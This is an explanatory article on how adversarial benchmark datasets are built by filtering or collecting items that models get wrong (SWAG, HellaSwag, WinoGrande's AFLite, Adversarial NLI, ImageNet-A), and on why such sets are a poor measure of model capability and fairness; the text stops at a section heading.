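# Adversarial dataset construction: how it stress-tests models, and why it is a poor measure of fairness

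## What adversarial dataset construction is and what it is used for

Adversarial dataset construction is a way of making tests for artificial intelligence systems out of questions or images that one or more existing models get wrong. Researchers use it to look for weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, to keep tests difficult as models improve, and to look for prejudice against social groups.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, built an adversarial dataset from MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Most of the 18 language models they tested scored between 80 and 90 per cent on MNLI. They then used the strongest of these models to filter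 the pairs, removing every pair that simple classifiers could usually label correctly from that model's internal representation of the text. No model scored above 45 per cent on the remaining pairs, where random guessing among the three labels would score about 33 per cent.

Nobody had retrained the models in between. The collapse does show that MNLI contains a good number of pairs that are hard for all 18 models, including those that had no part in the filtering, but it does not show that the models are only 45 per cent good at inference. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains that anyone can build a test from only the errors of a given model, and the model will score zero on it. A model that answers 90 questions in 100 correctly and one that answers 99 correctly would each score zero on the questions it missed. Careful human annotators often disagree with the majority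 for good reasons, so a competent person could also score zero on a set of such disagreements. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on sets of this kind are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He treats whether such sets can still rank models as a separate question.

### Benchmarks, saturation and the adversary model

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe the phenomenon directly, so the score is useful only to the extent that it reflects the phenomenon.

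Over time, benchmarks stop separating the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one on which the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score yet observed. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top scores converge. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. *MMGist* (2026), a study of benchmarks that combine images and text, found a similar pattern in individual questions. Across 18 benchmarks and 12 models, 49.7 per cent of questions had an average accuracy above 90 per cent.

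Saturation can be good news. If the benchmark is valid, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, it means that models have learned the task. It is a nuisance for anyone who needs to tell models apart, and the usual response is a harder release. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) cites MMLU-Pro, a successor to a popular knowledge test, which raised the number of answer options from four to ten and added questions that need more reasoning. Another common remedy, which Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, traces through a string of image benchmarks, is to keep the examples that current models still get wrong. (A model also counts as wrong when the label is wrong, which is one of the remedy's main hazards.)

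The candidate pool is all the items available before any selection. The adversary model is the model whose errors determine which items enter the dataset, and the kept items are the ones selected. An evaluated model is any model later scored on the finished dataset. It may be the adversary model itself, another model built on the same base, or an unrelated model.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, the models that determine which items count as hard are also the models being tested. The study has a pool of 2,092 items and a "hard" subset of the 245 that at least one of its seven graders judged incorrectly. The researchers acknowledge that this subset leans towards whatever their current graders find difficult, and they added 139 newly written hard items to offset the circularity. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking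 describe?*, makes the general point that a ranking describes the population of items kept during construction, and that when models select the items, this population depends on which models were used.

### Filtering, collecting and perturbing

Adversarial filtering is one of several ways to build an adversarial dataset. It starts from existing items and removes those that are easy for an adversary model. Its simplest form is the failure screen, which keeps an item only if one or more named models answer it wrongly. The filter applied to MNLI is more elaborate.

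Adversarial collection instead asks people to write examples that a model will get wrong. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a natural language inference benchmark, annotators wrote examples meant to fool a model but not another person, and the researchers needed a separate step to check that the examples were correct. Models trained on these examples achieved the best results of the time on existing benchmarks for the same task. A third method, perturbation, makes small changes to existing items to provoke errors.

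Dataset makers also combine these methods. In *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword an existing social-bias benchmark, then selected the rewordings that caused model errors. Average accuracy fell from about 95 per cent to 57.5 per cent.

The word "adversarial" can refer to how people built a dataset or to how hard it is for current models, and a dataset built to be hard for models may not stay that way. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, reserve the word for questions that are much easier for people than for models. By their measure, two of the four datasets they examined had become easier for models than for skilled humans. Items that a model got wrong in 2020 show that model's weaknesses, but researchers need to test again whether they are hard for later models.

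### Two meanings of "bias" and two of "fair"

In the literature on test construction, "bias" often means an accidental cue in the data that lets a model answer correctly without doing the task. "Dataset shortcut" is a clearer name for such a cue, because in ordinary speech calling a system biased means it treats some people worse than others.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models write sentence pairs for natural language inference, then trained classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair. The task makes no sense without the first sentence, yet these classifiers got between 86 and 96 per cent right, so they could infer the labels from the wording of the second sentence alone. The researchers also searched the same texts for stereotypes, by looking for words that cluster around terms for gender, race and age.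 They call both findings "biases". *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of the field, found that papers use "bias" in different and even inconsistent senses without explaining the difference.

The senses overlap in places. If a body of text keeps pairing certain professions with men, a model can use the pairing as a shortcut and reproduce a stereotype. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) singles out such correlations as ones that developers have reason to stop models from learning. Most shortcuts don't involve stereotypes. For example, if contradictory sentence pairs in a dataset contain the word "not" more often than other pairs do, removing that cue improves the dataset but doesn't change how the model treats women or Muslims.

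The best argument for filtering is that models can solve some items by shortcuts. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed and tested AFLite, an existing filter meant to remove such items. After filtering, the best scores fell by 30 points on SNLI, an older inference dataset, and by 20 points on the image collection ImageNet. The researchers regard filtering as a way to estimate progress more reliably, since the original scores included answers reached by shortcuts.

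Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that filtering can remove items made easy by trivial cues, but object that it can also remove all coverage of skills the adversary model has mastered. The model may answer correctly because it exploited a cue or because it understood the sentence, and a filter based only on whether the answer was right treats both cases alike.

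"Fair" is also ambiguous. When Phang and colleagues write that adversarial sets "may not be fair", they mean fairness between models, since a set may be unduly hard for models that share a base with the adversary model. A comparison is fair in this sense if the test favours no evaluated model over another. Bowman and Dahl argue that an unfair comparison creates a perverse incentive, because a new model can top the ranking by making different errors from the adversary model's, even if it doesn't make fewer.

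Comparing models fairly is different from testing whether they treat social groups fairly. An arithmetic test could compare models fairly without showing how they treat people, and a test about ethnic minorities could still be rigged against one developer's models.

### What a fairness test may measure

In model testing, "fairness" and "social bias" can refer to at least three different quantities, and filtering examples by model errors affects each one differently.

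A group gap is the difference between a model's error rates on items about, or from, two social groups. A classifier that misreads 12 per cent of product reviews written in one dialect and 5 per cent of those in another has a group gap of seven percentage points. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) describes this kind of harm as poor performance for the people using the system. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives several formal criteria, of which the corresponding one is Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. This requires the prediction Ŷ to be statistically independent of the group A once the true answer Y is fixed, so that error rates are equal across groups for every true answer.

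A counterfactual pair consists of two items that are identical except for the social group named, and the tester checks whether the model's answer changes between them. For example, the answer changes if the model advises refusing Ahmed's loan application but approving Andrew's when every other word is the same. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness testing, requires the two versions to match byte for byte outside the one marked value. If the model makes the same mistake on both versions, the group made no difference. Baldini and colleagues attribute such errors to brittleness, a tendency to err after small changes of wording.

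The remaining quantity is a lean towards stereotypes. If a model is told only that a young man and an old man were sitting at a computer, and is asked which of them could not use it, answering "the old man" shows such a lean. The benchmark BBQ contains many questions like this, where the correct answer is that the text does not say. *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the usual score as 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1), where r is the share of answers naming a person that follow the stereotype. If a model faces 100 such questions, correctly declines to choose on 80, follows the stereotype on 15 and goes against it on 5, then r is 0.75, the error rate is 0.2, and the score is 10. A score of zero would mean no lean in either direction.

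A model can do well on one of these quantities and badly on another. For example, it might have no group gap because it errs equally often whichever group an item mentions, yet nearly all its errors might follow the stereotype. A "bias" test therefore needs to specify which quantity it measures. This is a matter of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. In their review of 445 language-model benchmarks, 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

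*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives two classical checks: a test's scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and diverge from scores on tests of different properties (discriminant validity). If a social-bias test keeps only items that some model got wrong, the second check is the harder one to pass. Those errors can have any cause, so the scores may only track how error-prone the evaluated models are in general.

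### Searching for failures and measuring their rate

Whether a filtered dataset can serve as a search for failures, a measuring instrument, or both depends on the kind of claim it is used to support. An existence claim holds that a model can fail in a certain way. A rate claim holds that it fails that way in some proportion of cases, more often than another model, or more often for one group than for another.

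One reproducible failure is enough to show that a failure is possible, however contrived the search that found it. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if the procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, or by 20 when ε is 5 per cent. Finding no failure barely changes those odds when the behaviour is rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that if red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, identifies no risks, this does not imply that the risks are low.

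Kaur lists three further requirements for claims about rates: a sufficiently large sample, test inputs that represent the conditions of use, and results that generalise beyond the particular items. Sample size alone can determine whether a result is informative. If a model causes no harm on 520 prompts, the odds that it causes harm once in 200 prompts rather than once in 100 rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it causes harm once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000 rise by a factor of only about 1.3. Both figures assume independent prompts drawn at the rate in question, and filtering a dataset for errors deliberately breaks that assumption.

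Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red-teaming has made this same shift, from producing qualitative findings to producing success rates that people compare across systems. They argue that such a rate estimates a quantity in a population, and that comparing two rates makes sense only after someone has specified the population and shown that the test measures that quantity.

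Of the three fairness quantities, only a changed answer within a counterfactual pair can be shown by a single case. If the result reproduces, one pair establishes that naming a different group changed what the model did. A group gap and a lean towards stereotypes are rates, so no single item can show either, and selection can distort both without anyone noticing. If a tester takes the model with the score of 10 and keeps only the 20 questions it got wrong, its accuracy on the new set is zero and its score becomes 50, though its answers are the same.

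A reader needs information about the pool to calculate a failure rate from the kept items. The 245 hard items in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* are useful for studying how graders fail. Because the paper also reports the pool's size, a reader can work out that at least one of the seven graders failed on 11.7 per cent of the items in the pool.

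## How items are selected: the main procedures

Builders of adversarial datasets mostly use one of four procedures. They replace a question's wrong answers with harder ones, filter a finished pool with many small classifiers, screen items against complete models, or have people write items that a model gets wrong. They hope to remove shortcuts, or questions too easy to distinguish good models from each other, but each procedure selects items based on a model's errors.

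### Replacing wrong answers: SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) devised the original form of adversarial filtering while building *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday events. Each question gives a video caption and the start of the next one, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and asks which of four endings follows. The correct ending comes from the real caption, but the three false ones have to be invented. People who write false answers tend to leave stylistic traces, such as a favourite word or a typical length, that models can use as shortcuts.

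The researchers therefore had a language model write the false endings, 1,023 of them for each caption. The filter narrows these to nine that a classifier has trouble telling from the real ending. It repeats four steps:

1. Split the captions at random, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
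3. For each caption in the test part, find the easy false endings, meaning those that the classifier rates as less realistic than the real one.
4. Replace two of the easy endings with unused ones that the classifier rates as more realistic.

The loop stops when the classifier's accuracy stops falling. For SWAG, accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to close to chance. Crowd workers then ranked the real ending against five of the surviving false ones and marked any gibberish. They put the real ending first or second 73.7 per cent of the time, and the researchers built questions from those cases.

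The researchers deliberately limited the four small models in the SWAG classifier to the lengths of the texts, how predictable the wording was, and word patterns in the second sentence. None of this should reveal what happens next in a video, so a classifier that identifies a false ending has probably used a shortcut. Here the classifier's error is reasonable evidence that a question has no shortcut, at least of the kinds these small models can learn. People answered 88 per cent of the finished questions correctly, and the best models of the time scored below 60 per cent.

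Google's language model BERT soon scored over 86 per cent on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how by training and testing BERT on the endings alone, without the caption that each ending was supposed to follow. It still scored 74.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Shuffling the words in each ending but keeping the caption lowered its score by less than 10 points. With the caption removed and the words shuffled, it scored 60.4 per cent, more than the best earlier model had scored on the intact questions. SWAG's false endings evidently still contained stylistic traces that the small classifiers had been too weak to find.

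BERT had made SWAG too easy, so the researchers ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier. On the endings that SWAG's generator had produced, BERT's accuracy settled at about 75 per cent however many endings the filter swapped, because nearly all of the candidates differed recognisably from human writing. When the researchers generated new endings with GPT, an early OpenAI model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.
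Producing a harder dataset therefore required a stronger generator as well as a stronger classifier.

HellaSwag, the resulting dataset, has 70,000 questions from video captions and from the how-to site WikiHow. BERT's accuracy on WikiHow settled at roughly 40 per cent for endings of two sentences and 50 per cent for three, since longer machine-written text has more room for detectable errors. The researchers chose two sentences. Some of the false endings left by the filter also seemed realistic to people, who at first picked the real ending for the video captions only 60 per cent of the time. Workers replaced such endings over several rounds until human accuracy reached 94 per cent. On the finished dataset, BERT-Large, the version used as the filter, scored 47.3 per cent, while groups of five people, deciding by majority, scored 95.6 per cent.

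Changing the classifier also changed the basis for selection, because BERT-Large takes both the context and the ending as input. It can detect a false ending because the style is odd or because the ending makes no sense after the caption, and the filter replaces the ending in either case. The false endings that remain are those that BERT-Large misclassifies for any reason. BERT-Large still scored higher than every other model in the study, so the errors were not peculiar to it. One older model, ESIM with ELMo word representations, fell from 59 per cent on SWAG to 33.3 per cent on the new dataset.

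Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually, and proposed then building a new dataset with the best generator and classifier available. But the original is still in use. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on HellaSwag and on GoldenSwag, a later, cleaned-up version that keeps about 1,500 of the roughly 10,000 questions. The clean-up left the ranking of models largely unchanged, and it didn't make the scores better at predicting how models do on other tasks that need unstated everyday knowledge.

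### AFLite: removing predictable items

Swapping wrong answers requires a machine that can write plausible ones. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", to filter questions that people had already written.

The researchers based their dataset on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles written by experts. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the reader must work out that "it" is the trophy. A twin sentence replaces "large" with "small", which changes the answer to the suitcase. Language models had reached about 90 per cent accuracy on a variant of this test. The researchers had crowd workers write 77,000 new questions in twin pairs. Three other workers checked each question, and 53,000 passed.

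AFLite does not retrain a large model in every round, which is what makes it light. A large model converts each item into a fixed list of numbers, called its representation, and the filter works only with these numbers from then on. For WinoGrande, the researchers first tuned the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, threw those questions away, and used the tuned model to represent the remaining 47,000. A round then goes as follows:

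1. Split the items at random into a training set of fixed size and a held-out remainder. Do this m times.
2. For each split, train a linear classifier on the training set. A linear classifier only weighs and adds up the numbers in the representation, so it is weak compared with the model that produced them.
3. Have each classifier predict the answers to its held-out items.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
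5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to k of them, provided that each scores at least τ (tau).

The filter repeats the round on the remaining items. It stops when fewer than k items reach the threshold, or when the pool shrinks to a preset size. WinoGrande used 64 splits, training sets of 10,000 items, k = 500 and a threshold of τ = 0.75, and ended with 12,282 questions.

A round with six items is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the representation is a single number and every answer is yes or no. Each classifier trains on four items and predicts the answers for the other two. Its cut-off is halfway between the average of its "yes" training items and the average of its "no" training items. There are nine ways to hold out one item of each kind, so m is 9 and every item receives three predictions. For example, when B and D are held out, the "no" average is 2.5 (from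 A and C), the "yes" average is 5 (from E and F), and the cut-off is 3.75. The classifier gets B, at 4, wrong and D, at 10, right.

| Item | Number | Answer | Correct predictions | Predictability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | no | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| C | 5 | no | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| D | 10 | yes | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| E | 7 | yes | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| F | 3 | yes | 0 of 3 | 0.00 |

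With τ = 0.75 and k = 3, the filter removes A, D and E. It keeps F, which no classifier got right. F might be a subtle question, or its answer key might be wrong.

Some of the questions removed from WinoGrande contained a clear shortcut. In one, a monkey loves balls and ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting. The positive word describes the thing the monkey likes, so a model can answer by matching positive with positive, without reasoning about the situation. Simple word counts miss this pattern because it depends on the structure of the sentence, not on any one word. Sakaguchi and colleagues also used KL divergence, a standard measure of difference between distributions, to measure how far apart the two answer classes were in the representation. Removing questions at random barely changed the divergence, from 2.53 to 2.51, while AFLite cut it to 0.12.

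#### The theory behind the score

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* supplied a justification a year later. Call the full pool D, a subset of it S, the representation Φ, and the family of classifiers M. The researchers define the "representation bias" of S as the accuracy to expect if one holds out a random part T, trains a classifier from M on the rest of S, and tests it on T:

R(Φ, S, M) = E[accuracy on T of the classifier trained on S without T]

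The ideal filter, which they call AFOPT, would find the subset of at least n items with the smallest R. No computer can do this for a large pool, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of items. But R can be rewritten as a sum with one term per item:

R(Φ, S, M) = Σ p(i), where p(i) = (1/|S|) × E[accuracy on item i when i is held out]

The predictability score estimates the expectation in p(i). The six-item example illustrates the equality, since the classifiers made 12 correct predictions out of 18, or 0.67, which is also the average of the six scores. Removing the items with the highest scores first is a sensible heuristic for lowering R, because those items contribute most to it. But removing an item changes the training data for all the others, so the filter must recompute the scores each round, and it may never reach the best subset.

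The derivation shows why AFLite makes the labels hard to predict from Φ. It doesn't resolve Bowman and Dahl's objection that a filter can remove skills along with cues, because R has no term that distinguishes them. AFLite removes mainly shortcuts only if a linear classifier can easily use the shortcuts but can't easily do the real task.

The researchers built artificial data that met these two conditions by arranging points in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and giving 75 per cent of the points additional telltale features that a linear classifier could use. When the gap between circles was clearest, AFLite reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5 to 50.7 per cent, while the accuracy of a classifier that could draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0 to 90.7 per cent. When the gap was narrowest, the curved classifier's accuracy fell further, from 83.8 to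 70.7 per cent. Real text may not meet both conditions, because a good language model's representation can make the meaning itself easy for a linear classifier to use.

#### What happened to SNLI

AFLite reduced SNLI's training set from 550,000 sentence pairs to 92,000. The accuracy of RoBERTa, the best-scoring model, fell from 92.6 to 62.6 per cent. The smaller training set explains little of this fall, since RoBERTa reached 88.3 per cent when trained on 92,000 randomly selected pairs. Filtering repeatedly also contributed to the fall. When the researchers instead removed the most predictable pairs in one go, with a single model, accuracy was 72.1 per cent on a set of the same size.

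Some of the drop comes from lost shortcuts. Accuracy fell from 72.0 to 48.5 per cent for a version of RoBERTa that was given only the second sentence of each pair. However, human accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 per cent, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter may have removed items that were "genuinely easy".

In the published examples, the filter removed both a mislabeled pair and a sound but easy one. The mislabeled pair was "The dog is catching a treat" and "The cat is not catching a treat", with the label "contradiction". The sentences don't contradict each other, so a model that gives the expected answer has probably learned to associate "not" with that label. In the easy pair, the first sentence describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the second is "A man smiles". The label is correct, and any reader can see why. The filter kept a pair in which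 the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the second is "A man giving a speech". Its label is "neutral", meaning that the second sentence may or may not be true, but many readers would disagree.

Filtering also had the side effect of splitting up many of WinoGrande's twin sentences. The Winograd test used twins to guard against shortcuts, because a model that relies only on the words they share will get one of them wrong. AFLite judges each sentence separately, so it often removes only one twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that about a third of the filtered questions had lost their twin, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. That paper also argues that many of the remaining sentences don't meet the original criteria for a Winograd puzzle.

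The filtering did not keep WinoGrande hard for long. The best model scored 79.1 per cent at its release, against 94 per cent for people, and UNICORN later reached 91.2 per cent. *WinoWhat* (2025), a paraphrased version of the questions, lists a score of 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, given only a few examples. Gevers and Daelemans found that this paraphrasing changed the ranking of models noticeably, unlike the revisions of HellaSwag and two other commonsense benchmarks. The ranking on WinoGrande therefore depends partly on how its sentences are worded.

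### Failure screens and panel filters

Failure screens and panel filters use complete models instead of small classifiers. Suppose there are J models, and let c(x) be the number of them that answer item x correctly. The keep rules are:

- Failure screen: keep x if c(x) = 0.
- Panel filter: keep x if c(x) < r, for some chosen number r.

A screen needs only the items, their answer keys and a list of models. The builder goes through the pool once, stopping at the end or when there are enough items. The image collection ImageNet-A came from a screen of this kind. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test covering many academic subjects, keeps an exact-answer question only if every model on its panel fails it, but lets one model pass a multiple-choice question because it might have guessed.

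Panel filters are usually more lenient. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) drops a question if more than four of eight models answer it correctly, so r is 5. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) says that the coding set BigCodeBench-Hard takes tasks that models solve in fewer than half of their attempts, and adds two requirements about the length and complexity of the solution.

The number of items that survive depends heavily on whether the builder requires every model to fail or only more than half of them. Suppose five models each answer 80 per cent of a pool correctly and their errors are independent. All five fail on an item with probability 0.2⁵, or about 3 items in 10,000. At least three fail with probability 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³, or about 579 in 10,000. Real models tend to fail on the same items, so both numbers would be higher, but requiring all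 models to fail would still keep far fewer items. That rule also becomes stricter with every model the builder adds, which is not necessarily true of a majority rule.

The rules also limit the scores of the screening models. Under "all must fail", each model scores zero on the kept items, as in Bowman's example, apart from any variation between runs. Under "fewer than half may pass", the models' average score on the kept items must be below 50 per cent, because fewer than half of them pass each item.

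A screen is meant to remove easy items. It removes those that are easy for the screening models, but also hard items that they answer correctly by chance. A model choosing at random among four options will answer about a quarter of the items correctly, however difficult they are.

A panel filter can come closer to detecting shortcuts if the builder first withholds what a model would need to do the task properly. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* applies this to QuALITY, a set of 3,972 questions meant to test reading of long passages. Three models answered the questions without seeing the passages, and the researchers dropped every question that at least two of them got right. Random guessing among four options would remove 15.6 per cent of the questions (3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³). The filter removed 49.7 per cent, so the models could answer a large share of the questions from the wording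 or from what they already knew. The three screening models necessarily score low without the passage on the remaining questions, because the filter kept only questions that most of them got wrong. The researchers therefore reported their QuALITY results for eight other models.

If a procedure keeps only items that every model fails, the builder cannot use the models' results to tell impossible items from very hard ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) contains 642 programming tasks, each solved by at least one leading model, which confirms that all of them are solvable. A Hard split of 51 tasks was then chosen using model failures and another round of expert audits. Scores on this split range from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent, but they do not separate the top four systems.

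The Hard split also magnifies differences between systems. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tied on the other 591 tasks, but on the 51 hard ones Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30. That gap of 16 tasks is about 31 percentage points on the Hard split and 2.5 points on the whole benchmark. The larger figure is useful for finding where the two systems differ, and the smaller for judging how often they differ on this benchmark.

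### Adversarial collection: Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

The researchers behind *Adversarial NLI* collected their examples over three rounds.

A writer saw a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would classify differently. The model answered immediately and showed the probability it gave each label. If the model was wrong, the writer explained why it might have failed and moved on. Otherwise, the writer tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later rounds.

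Two other people then checked each sentence that had fooled the model. If they disagreed, a third decided, and the researchers discarded the example if there was still no agreement with the writer. Only confirmed errors could enter the test set, but the training set also included attempts the model had answered correctly. At the end of each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the enlarged data and made it the next adversary. The first adversary was BERT-Large, and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models. The system picked one model from the group at random each turn so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The researchers presented the procedure as one that could continue indefinitely.

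The checking was essential. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7 per cent of examples, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 18.3 per cent. In the second round the figures were 16.6 and 8.1 per cent, so the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. The model also became harder to fool, with the average number of attempts per passage rising from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the second.

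The researchers hoped to expose weaknesses and leave models fewer shortcuts, and they partly succeeded. A model trained on SNLI and MNLI that saw only the second sentence scored 29 to 33 per cent on the three test sets, no better than chance, so shortcuts learned from those datasets no longer worked. But when the researchers added the new data to its training, it scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 per cent, because the writers had left cues of their own. In the second and third rounds, a model that also saw the passage scored less than three points higher. The researchers attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the test.

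The rule selects sentences that a person can think of and that one particular model gets wrong. The first round's adversary, a BERT model, scores zero on that round's test set by design, while a RoBERTa model trained on the same two datasets scored 47.6 per cent. In the second round, RoBERTa was the adversary and scored 19.3 per cent, against 28.9 per cent for the first round's BERT model, even though RoBERTa was better on both SNLI and MNLI. The writers' choices also affect which examples are selected. In a sample of the first round's examples, 38 per cent depended on numbers, often dates and ages. This figure reflects what fooled BERT and what occurred to the writers, so it is not an estimate of how often inference in ordinary text depends on numbers.

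*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a permanent web platform. It opened with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Anyone running a task needs a model, a pool of writers and, for some tasks, passages to write about. The platform shows writers which words most influenced the model's answer, which helps them find the model's weak points. Researchers have since worked with human writers in a similar way to produce social-bias tests such as JUBAKU.

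The method differed across the four tasks. For sentiment analysis, the researchers found that editing real product or service reviews produced more varied language than writing from scratch. For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. For about half of the entries after the first round, the analysts also wrote a second version with the smallest change that would reverse the correct label, such as turning a hateful statement into a harmless one. Such a pair tests whether the model's prediction changes when the correct label does, which a single difficult sentence can't test.

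Kiela and colleagues warn that writers may concentrate on one flaw and neglect others, so that a newer model fails on things its predecessor had learned. They recommend testing on all earlier rounds and on good fixed test sets, as well as on the latest round. The data may also follow the adversary model too closely, so they suggest using several models with different designs. The fourth round of the inference task used two. They concede that "we can't" account for models that don't exist yet, and only hope that a varied group of current models comes close enough.

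Adversarial examples also cost more to collect. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and the cost rises as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues argue that the data may be worth the expense if the benchmark lasts longer. Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that regularly updated collections resist saturation, though they couldn't separate the effect of adversarial design from the effect of age, because many adversarial benchmarks are newer.

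Dynabench reports the validated model error rate, which a fixed adversarial test set cannot provide. This is the number of model errors that people confirmed, divided by the number of examples that writers submitted. At launch it ranged from 33.2 per cent for inference to 43.9 per cent for hate speech. Because the denominator includes the examples the model got right, it is a real failure rate, and a better model can lower it. But it is the failure rate under attack by a particular group of writers. *Adversarial NLI* cautions that even comparing successive models on one task requires the writers' skill and the difficulty of the passages to remain constant. Its third round broke that condition by adding news, fiction and transcripts of speech. The confirmed error rate rose slightly to 8.6 per cent overall, but fell to 6.9 per cent on Wikipedia passages alone.

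## Robustness tests: whether failures carry over to other models and respond to training

An adversarial dataset is most useful when one model's errors recur in others. If a photograph fools image classifiers with different designs, they share a weakness that a researcher can find by searching with only one of them. The clearest evidence of this comes from image recognition research between 2019 and 2021.

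### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs on the web. They used 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, chosen so that any error would be glaring, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Download photographs of each class from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, relying on the labels that users had given them.
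2. Run two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. Discard the photograph if any crop gets the right answer, or if either version gives the correct class a probability above 15 per cent.
3. Allow each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times.
4. Pick out by hand the clear photographs that show only one of the classes.

The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on confusions left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those. The full dataset has 7,500 photographs, and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90 per cent correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually do at least that well on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

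The two filtering models fail on ImageNet-A by design, so the researchers trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch. It scored 2.17 per cent, where guessing would give 0.5. DenseNet-121, a network with a different design, scored about 2 per cent. The researchers then tried various remedies:

| Model or training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2.17 |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist tiny pixel changes | 1.68 |
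| ResNet-50, trained on photographs with the textures of artworks | 2.30 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends several distortions of an image | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as many images | 11.41 |
| ResNet-152, a deeper network | 6.1 |
| ResNet-152 with redesigned blocks (Res2Net) | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2 |

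Training with artistic textures had greatly improved robustness to synthetic corruptions, such as added noise or blur, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. Anyone testing only with synthetic corruptions would have overestimated how much this training helps with difficult real photographs. Training on ImageNet-A didn't help either. After fine-tuning on 80 per cent of the set, the ordinary ResNet-50 still scored below 2 per cent on the rest. The photographs evidently don't share a simple pattern that a model can learn from 6,000 examples.

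Failures carry over less consistently in language tests. The filtered MNLI pairs were hard for all 18 models that Phang and colleagues tested. But in the second round of Adversarial NLI, an older BERT model did better than RoBERTa, the model the writers had been trying to fool. Hendrycks and colleagues cite another filtered text dataset on which BERT's errors didn't reliably carry over even to a weaker model. They point out that text filters usually remove only the easiest items, while their own filter keeps only the hardest.

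### The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

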